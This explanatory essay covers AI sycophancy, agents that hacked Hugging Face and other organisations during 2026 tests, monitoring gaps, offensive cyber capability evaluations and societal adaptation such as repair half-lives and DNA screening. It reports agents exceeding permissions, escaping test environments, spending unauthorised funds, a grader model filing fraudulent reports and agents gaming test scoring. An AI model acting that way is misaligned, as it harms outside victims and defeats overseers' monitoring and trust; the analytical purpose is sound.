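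OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault to how the company trained the update. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, other software or people score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, known as *reward signals*, and for this update it added one based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" clicks. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

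Invented scores for two replies to someone with a bad business plan show how this can happen.

| | Main score | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the flattering reply once approval counts for more than 37.5% of the total, even though neither reply has changed. A thumbs-down may still be useful evidence of a bad answer in most other conversations.

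Before releasing the update, OpenAI also gave it to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. This test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it also measured approval, so the update did well for much the same reason that it was sycophantic. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

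OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it knew from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

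OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly, even though so many people used ChatGPT, because it had a working earlier version to return to and hardly anyone could have come to rely on an update that was only a few days old. The fault was also easy to notice and attribute, since flattery appeared in ordinary conversations soon after a known change. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and restoring the old model would not reverse decisions that people had already made.

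OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first. These changes are well suited to catching another model with an unpleasant personality. The more general lesson, that training can reward something other than what the developer wants, was harder to apply, and the problem recurred the following year in systems that could do much more than talk.

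### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Agents looking for a way to cheat got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which covers a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November, reports that about 700 agents took part. The agents obtained credentials for important systems, but Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. California alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

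OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of those messages. Their repairs fixed some security problems and addressed the outage, but not the behaviour that had caused it. They let testing resume, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

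Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Without that exchange, Hugging Face might have spent longer defending itself against an attacker it couldn't identify.

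OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' written reasoning during the tests in which they broke into Hugging Face. It estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that software after studying the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the software would have worked on a new kind of attack.

Other incidents took longer to find. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, and another that made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody had given it. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers Anthropic's July 30 disclosure of its own incidents, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts*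 (Anthropic, 2026) describes what the company did next.

| Incident and date | Harm | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests, from April | Breaches of three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, at least three months after the first | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
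| Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | An AI agent entered a government health-insurance system | The government learned of it on September 10, 84 days later | Notification of the government; California cites Australian government websites in its lawsuit |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June 26 | An OpenAI agent spent funds without permission | OpenAI discovered it in September and disclosed it in October | OpenAI blocked live internet access in training and tests and extended its monitoring |
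| Hugging Face, July 9–13 | Stolen credentials, access to five datasets, and the cost of repair | OpenAI saw early signs in late May, raised the alarm on July 19 and disclosed its role on July 21 | OpenAI stopped the tests, deactivated the main model involved and paused some training |
| Outside chatbot, September 20 | An OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during training | OpenAI noticed within minutes, but California alleges that the run continued for two hours | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models |

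Several of these incidents happened during testing or training rather than in public products. They still count as deployment because the agents could affect real networks. OpenAI reports that the July attack didn't affect its customers' data or the operation of its products, so a company that counted only harm to its customers would have found almost none.

Behaviour in such tests may also differ from behaviour in a product. OpenAI had left out several safeguards to measure the most its models could do. When it later repeated this type of test with the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT, it found that attempts to compromise computer systems could be more than 100 times rarer. The incidents are therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT would attack someone, although Hugging Face still had to deal with the agents OpenAI ran without those safeguards.

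An 84-day delay before disclosure is serious even if the intrusion did little damage. Until the victim is told, it can't check what the agent copied or close the weakness it used, and someone else may find that weakness too. AI development can also advance in that time, as it did during the eight-week Active Site trial.

The number of public cases understates how often developers have lost control of agents. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by November 16 but had told investigators of more than 80. Nobody has tested these allegations in court, and the 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI has also informed over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security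 overhaul* (2026). That number isn't directly comparable with the incident counts, because one incident can affect several organisations and some of the organisations may have suffered no harm.

Outside investigators examined only part of the main case. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the events of July 7 to 13. Those dates cover most of the attack but leave out the warnings in May and June, which are more useful for learning why nobody stopped it.

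### Pauses and restarts

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the cost and the delay to its research were great. A developer can therefore pause training despite commercial pressure to continue, at least after an attack that has become public.

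The incident on September 20 led to a broader pause, whose length is disputed. California counts five days from OpenAI's announcement on September 25, while The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI counts from the incident, since it restarted training on October 1. The 11-day figure better measures how long training stopped, because the five-day figure covers only the time after the public learned of the pause.

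In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. This correction came before the public could use the model, and it is evidence that failures in testing can change a release decision. Expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o had not changed the decision to release it the year before.

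OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It then resumed training without access to the live internet. OpenAI reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. However, on October 22 METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

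One of the flaws OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a program many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not issued a new version. Users therefore remained exposed until OpenAI reported the problem and the developers released an update.

Misbehaviour continued after the restart. On October 6, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this by October 16, much faster than most of the cases from May and June. The faster disclosure may reflect better monitoring, but it is too early to be confident because any October incidents that take months to discover would not have been on the list yet.

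California is suing OpenAI to force further correction. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The state wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two would owe at most $400,000 in total. A court might count differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

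OpenAI has also announced that it will give outside researchers access to some of its internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Apollo Research, one of the groups involved, will look for signs of sabotage by models. It can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. This access could reveal failures sooner if the agreed periods include those when something went wrong.

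### Would unsafe systems fail in minor tasks first?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that organisations will discover unsafe systems before giving them important work. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system would have to do well at many less important tasks before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

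A clean record can be strong evidence. Suppose one new system in ten has a fault that makes it fail in 1% of tasks, minor or major. Only about 0.7% of the faulty systems would complete 500 minor tasks without failing. Among systems with a clean record, fewer than one in 1,000 would be faulty.

The calculation changes if some systems behave differently when tested. Suppose half of the faulty systems work perfectly whenever the stakes are low. All of these would pass, so about 5% of the systems with a clean record would be faulty. Making the test ten times longer would barely reduce that share.

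O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive AI system might recognise a test and "play along" until it could evade the people watching it. There is now some evidence that models adjust their behaviour to what they think a test measures. In the July incident, OpenAI found agents that had read about the test online and were reasoning about how it would score their answers. Some already had an answer that would have earned full marks but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the test also checked their method. This behaviour makes good test results harder to interpret, although it isn't the same as hiding a harmful aim until after release.

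Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings, that better AI can also help detect deception, and that other safeguards remain if detection fails. Records of agents' reasoning support part of this argument. In the cryptocurrency case, the agent wrote about whether it had permission to use the money before using it, which gave OpenAI clear evidence of what had gone wrong. But the company did not discover the case until more than two months later. These records can help prevent another failure only if somebody reads them in time, which is difficult when agents produce more work than people can review.

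The July incident also casts doubt on the assumption that people decide when a system moves from minor tasks to major ones. OpenAI had given its agents a test, and they gained administrator access to other computers that nobody had entrusted to them. A task that looks minor to the developer can still give a capable agent a chance to do serious damage. Keeping the test separate from real networks would restore the distinction between minor and major tasks, so the argument depends on security as well as on a gradual increase in trust.

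Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents trained to maximise a single score to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They mention an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI cites the same game as an early example of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar, but they were skilled enough to break into another company's systems, which made them dangerous as well as ineffective at the intended task.

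Even so, this failure came before a worse one. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", deactivated the main model and tightened its security. If systems become more capable gradually, the first ones to attempt something harmful will often do it badly, and people will have a chance to respond. This is the best reason to expect small failures before large ones, but it is weaker if capabilities jump suddenly, or if a system can judge that an attempt would fail and waits.

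Rare faults may also appear for the first time in important work. A trial of 500 tasks has about a 0.5% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, but in a million tasks that fault would occur ten times on average. If each failure delayed a company by a few hours, the company could learn from the first and prevent most of the rest. But if the first failure released a dangerous virus, the release could not be undone, and a repair could only help prevent another. For such hazards, developers have to learn from near misses, simulations and failures in related systems, and those lessons may not apply exactly.

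Warnings also do no good if people ignore or misread them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the owner of the thieving robot to shut it down immediately, whereas OpenAI's tests continued for weeks after the first signs of trouble. Some of those signs were hard to interpret. California alleges that on June 27 a monitoring tool reported agents searching for security flaws and that staff thought this was part of the test. Their interpretation was plausible because OpenAI was testing whether models could exploit such flaws, but an alarm is of little use if staff expect it to go off during normal work.

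An unnoticed failure can make the next one more likely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, has suggested that automated graders failed to detect cheating by OpenAI's agents in earlier training and so rewarded it. OpenAI's review gives this some support. It found that training had reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of the available tools, and that this may have contributed to the July attack. Training scores had also encouraged the fault in GPT-4o.

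In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish that a most-severe alert is false within 30 minutes of receiving it. If California's account of September 20 is right, the training run continued for about two hours after the alert. But staff may not have broken the rule, because the software may have given the alert a lower rating or may not have reached anyone immediately.

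## Societal adaptation and defence

A developer that responds to an alert can stop its own training run, but not a model that others have already downloaded or one that a less careful rival builds a few months later. Reducing the harm from those models depends on societal adaptation, such as training staff to recognise fraud or giving a hospital backup power.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish societal adaptation from measures that change what AI systems can do or who can get them. Climate policy similarly separates cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that still occurs. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on AI capabilities to become harder to maintain as development gets cheaper. By one estimate, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance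 for a tenth of that. Limits also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses to hinder terrorists is also less useful to medical students.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Avoidance* makes an attempt less likely by making it harder or threatening punishment. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. *Remedy* limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

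In one of the paper's examples, a criminal uses a language model to write *spear-phishing* messages, fraudulent messages aimed at particular people. He sends them to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign government. For avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise such messages and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it gets. The company's home government can also make working for the buyer less attractive to the company's engineers, because documents are often not enough to build a weapon without their know-how.

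Suppose that criminals make 200 such attempts a year, that 10% succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The expected yearly harm is $20 million. If avoidance prevents a quarter of the attempts, defence halves the chance of success and remedy cuts the loss by 40%, these three modest measures together reduce the harm by more than three-quarters, to 150 × 5% × $600,000, or $4.5 million. The figures are invented, and the reduction would be smaller if criminals responded by sending more messages, which would take little effort if a model wrote them.

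Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to larger threats:

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake media in an election | Criminalise interference; require proof that a person runs each social media account | Records of where an image came from; public awareness campaigns | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | International agreements to prosecute attackers; earlier detection of intruders | AI tools that find and repair flaws; shared information about attacks | Backup power; rehearsed repairs; compensation |
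| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automation until systems have proved trustworthy | Human approval; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful AI systems from their positions |

They offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any particular one would work. The last remedy is the most doubtful because it assumes that people who have lost control of important decisions still have enough power to regain it.

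To keep adapting, a society must repeatedly identify and assess risks, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this *resilience*. Knowing about a risk does not guarantee action. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and societies may have much less time to respond to AI. The people who need to act may not know what to do, may lack the money or staff, or may depend on other countries that do nothing.

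### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for these preparations an *adaptation buffer*, the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. The first system with a new capability may be very expensive, but reproducing that capability quickly becomes cheaper. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's graphics chip only a couple of years later.

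Governments can keep track of the most advanced systems by watching a few large clusters. It is much harder for them to keep a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone. They would have to watch more people every year, and the computers involved would keep getting smaller. Toner concludes that trying to block access indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective.

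She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities so that preparations begin before any model has them. She warns that even a longer buffer may be too short if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together. She is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of problem.

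One measure of the buffer is how far *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of AI capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has since widened.

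AISI made its estimate by matching each open model to an older closed model that performed similarly. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and like one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. This method measures how long open models took to catch up in the past, and they may take more or less time to match the next advance. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match closed models' unusually large jumps in April 2026.

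Some signs suggest that this will take longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but far worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such attacks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks in general may understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

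### Why a lag is not all usable time

Defenders can spend only part of a five-month lag making repairs. They first have to get access to the new model, use it to look for weaknesses and check what it finds. Then they have to write the repairs, and everyone who runs the affected software has to install them. If access takes two months and checking takes one, two months are left for the other steps.

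The buffer can also end early. Someone may steal a closed model or bypass its safeguards, and another company may sell a similar model long before anyone publishes one. A government with its own AI developers may not have to wait for anyone to sell or publish a similar model.

A simple formula shows how much the speed of repair matters. The *half-life* of unrepaired weaknesses is the time it takes defenders to repair half of those that remain. If it stays constant:

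*Share still unrepaired = ½^(usable months / half-life in months)*

| Usable time | Half-life of 2 months | Half-life of 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 87% |
| 5 months | 18% | 71% |
| 7 months | 9% | 62% |

An organisation with a repair half-life of two months fixes most of its weaknesses in a five-month buffer, while one with a half-life of ten months still has 71% of them. Two more months help the slower organisation only a little. The share repaired depends on usable time divided by half-life, so halving the half-life has the same effect as doubling the usable time.

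Repair alone is still unlikely to keep out an attacker who needs only one way in. If a network has ten independent weaknesses and each has an 18% chance of remaining after five months, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will remain. The formula leaves out new weaknesses that appear during the buffer. Measures that work even when a weakness remains, such as requiring a second form of identification or limiting what each account can reach, are therefore valuable too.

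### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access but did not release the model to the public, because it believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes independent tests. In one set, a model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model,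 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model, including the earlier version, had done before. Defenders who measure their buffer from a model's announcement may therefore not allow for how much that model improves afterwards.

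OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI lists the model's release to customers as April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could still monitor its customers and ban them, but it would have been wrong to assume that a comparable capability would stay out of commercial products for four months.

These simulations were easier than attacks on well-protected companies because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Many organisations could still be victims. A school district, for example, may have nobody watching its network at night.

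AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving by tracking the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Their success rates were so high that the tests could no longer measure the models precisely, and only six of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more.

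### What early access produced

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, began with about 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Google. In June, Anthropic announced it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the company and its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose services support much of the internet, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

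Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 such projects. By late May, the company had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

Firms can check and repair their own code faster because they do not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report and agree with it. Anthropic's customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help most where somebody already has the authority and staff to act on the findings.

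The open-source figures looked worse in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, analyses Anthropic's public record, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* breaks it down further.

| Open-source findings on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
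| Individually listed in the public record | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only 0.6% of the possible flaws were marked as fixed, but that percentage reflects delays in both reporting and repair. Anthropic had not yet listed most of the findings individually, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. Of the roughly 5,100 findings that Anthropic had reported, 4.3% were marked as fixed. Many of those reports were recent, since the number of listed findings had more than doubled in two months.

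The record probably misses many repairs. It shows only 15 more fixes between September 8 and November 2, although about 2,300 listed flaws were open at the start of that period, which would imply a half-life of about 16 years. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic updates its record in infrequent batches. It also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, twice the number marked as fixed, and maintainers often publish such an entry when they release a repair. In May, Anthropic gave an average repair time of two weeks for serious flaws, but an average over completed repairs would leave out the flaws that nobody had fixed, so neither two weeks nor 16 years is a good estimate of the real half-life.

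Finding more possible flaws can slow repair if many are false alarms. By May, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model estimated. By October, the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000. It introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

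By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet decided on nine. Curl is only one project and may not be typical, but reviewing the 19 rejected reports took time that its maintainer could have spent on repairs.

More than 1,600 of the listed findings were duplicates. VulnCheck attributes this partly to delay, because the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. When that person reports the flaw, the software becomes safer anyway. But the duplicates also show that others can find the same flaws without access to Anthropic's list, and an attacker who found them would not report them.

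Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details behind its figures. AISI's simulations showed an advantage over earlier models, but they tested the ability to carry out an attack rather than to find unknown flaws in real software. In a smaller exercise, AISI used several leading models to examine its own systems, and every model found something worth repairing, which gives Schneier's point some support. Defenders without access to the most advanced model can therefore still use part of the buffer.

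### Evidence of real attacks

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws (0.45%). This counts against the idea that publishing these flaws would quickly lead to a wave of attacks.

The number of recorded attacks may be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, which is how VulnCheck interprets the figure, or because defenders repaired the useful ones in time. These explanations have opposite implications for whether Project Glasswing was worthwhile, and the count can't distinguish between them. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. The figure covers only flaws credited to Anthropic, so it doesn't measure how often criminals use AI to exploit other weaknesses or to write fraudulent emails.

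AI agents really did break into Hugging Face, but the attack came from OpenAI's own test, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals manage the same thing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face also used AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, to help protect itself.

### What favours attackers and defenders

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own source code, which an outsider often can't see, and test a program before anyone uses it. They can also get access to a new model first, as Glasswing's partners did. If AI finds most of a program's flaws before release, even an attacker with an equally good model will have few left to find.

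Earlier security tools give some grounds for optimism. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Criminals can download many of these tools for free, but defenders made them a routine part of their work. However, an AI model can also link several flaws together and carry out the rest of the attack, so it reduces the need for human skill at more than one step.

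Attackers have a speed advantage because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must make sure that a repair won't break anything else. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned in an April strategy guide that attackers would gain "disproportionate benefit" in the near term because organisations had not designed their repair processes for so many flaws. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), which reports the warning, also cites a Verizon study in which about one in five security incidents, excluding errors and insider misuse, began when an attacker exploited a flaw. Faster repairs would do little to prevent the others, many of which begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee.

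Attempts are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The cheapest model was also less capable and didn't get as far. But if each $1.19 attempt had a 1% chance of success, a criminal would spend about $119 on average per success. The criminal would still need access to the network and a way to profit from the attack.

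The balance can differ between organisations that face the same attackers. Suppose half of all weaknesses are in large firms, where the number remaining halves every two months, and half are in hospitals and schools, where it halves every ten months. After five months, 44% of the weaknesses remain, and four-fifths of those are in hospitals and schools. Attackers who look for the easiest target will increasingly find it there, even though the total number of weaknesses has more than halved.

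Small organisations often have nobody to read a security report, and they may depend on old equipment that its manufacturer no longer repairs. A hospital may also be unable to switch off a machine for repairs while patients are using it. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, CSET analyst Jessica Ji says that infrastructure providers find repairs especially difficult, and that it is a "huge, open question" how much Glasswing will help organisations with fewer resources. She is also concerned that AI companies can choose which organisations receive this kind of protection.

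Some benefits reach smaller organisations without any effort on their part. A school that uses web-based email gets the provider's fixes automatically, and a clinic benefits from a safer browser as soon as it updates. The main gap is in software that an organisation has to maintain itself. Closing that gap requires people as well as tools, since a free model that finds 200 flaws is of little use to a clinic with one part-time technician to fix them.

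### Screening DNA orders

Preparing people for a new disease usually takes longer than fixing software, because somebody has to develop, test and distribute a vaccine or treatment. Avoidance is therefore especially valuable in biology. One form of it relies on many laboratories buying DNA from companies that make it to order.

A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. A specialist reviews any order that looks suspicious, and the supplier can ask questions, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Screening doesn't depend on how the customer learned what to order, so it remains an obstacle even if AI models get better at giving instructions. The Active Site trial did not test screening, because the organisers supplied the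 materials.

The main gap in screening is that some suppliers don't do it. Where the law doesn't require it, they can save time and money by skipping it. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. They would stop 76% of dangerous orders from buyers who chose a supplier at random, but none from a buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen. Persuading the last few suppliers to screen could therefore reduce the risk more than making existing checks more accurate.

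Screening also requires judgement. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a strict rule produces false alarms that delay legitimate research and cost suppliers money, while a looser rule may miss dangerous sequences. A list of known threats is less useful against a sequence that resembles nothing on it, and AI tools for biological design could make such sequences more common. Checking a customer's institution can also fail, because a dishonest customer may work at a respectable one. Laboratories with their own DNA-making machines don't need a supplier, so the machines would need some form of screening too.

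Toner suggests strengthening DNA screening during an adaptation buffer, citing rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. She also suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples. Most would also help in a natural pandemic, so they could be worth their cost even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

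### Restricting models or building resilience

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson began a public exchange with Kapoor and Narayanan about how far governments should rely on such preparations. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and accepted that its account fitted much of the economic evidence so far, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas an AI system that could build a better one might gain dangerous abilities faster than laws and institutions could respond.

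Kapoor and Narayanan set out Thompson's argument about risk in more detail in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He believes AI differs from earlier technologies because new abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't expect, including in hacking and biology. If AI is abnormal in this way, he suggests, governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on adaptation, because a society can't prepare a specific defence against a threat nobody has foreseen. Restricting release could at least give people time to find out what a new model can do.

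Kapoor and Narayanan call such a restriction "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They compare it with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which required decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and open models are only months behind closed ones.

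A serious attempt to keep a capability from spreading would have to expand. Governments might begin by delaying one model and end up licensing all capable models and banning open ones. Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier restrictions that failed or went too far. The American government, for example, tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it. It eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

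They want governments to fund resilience instead, including AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better DNA screening. These measures protect people whichever model an attacker uses, and they don't all fail at once if a cheaper way of training models makes a restriction useless.

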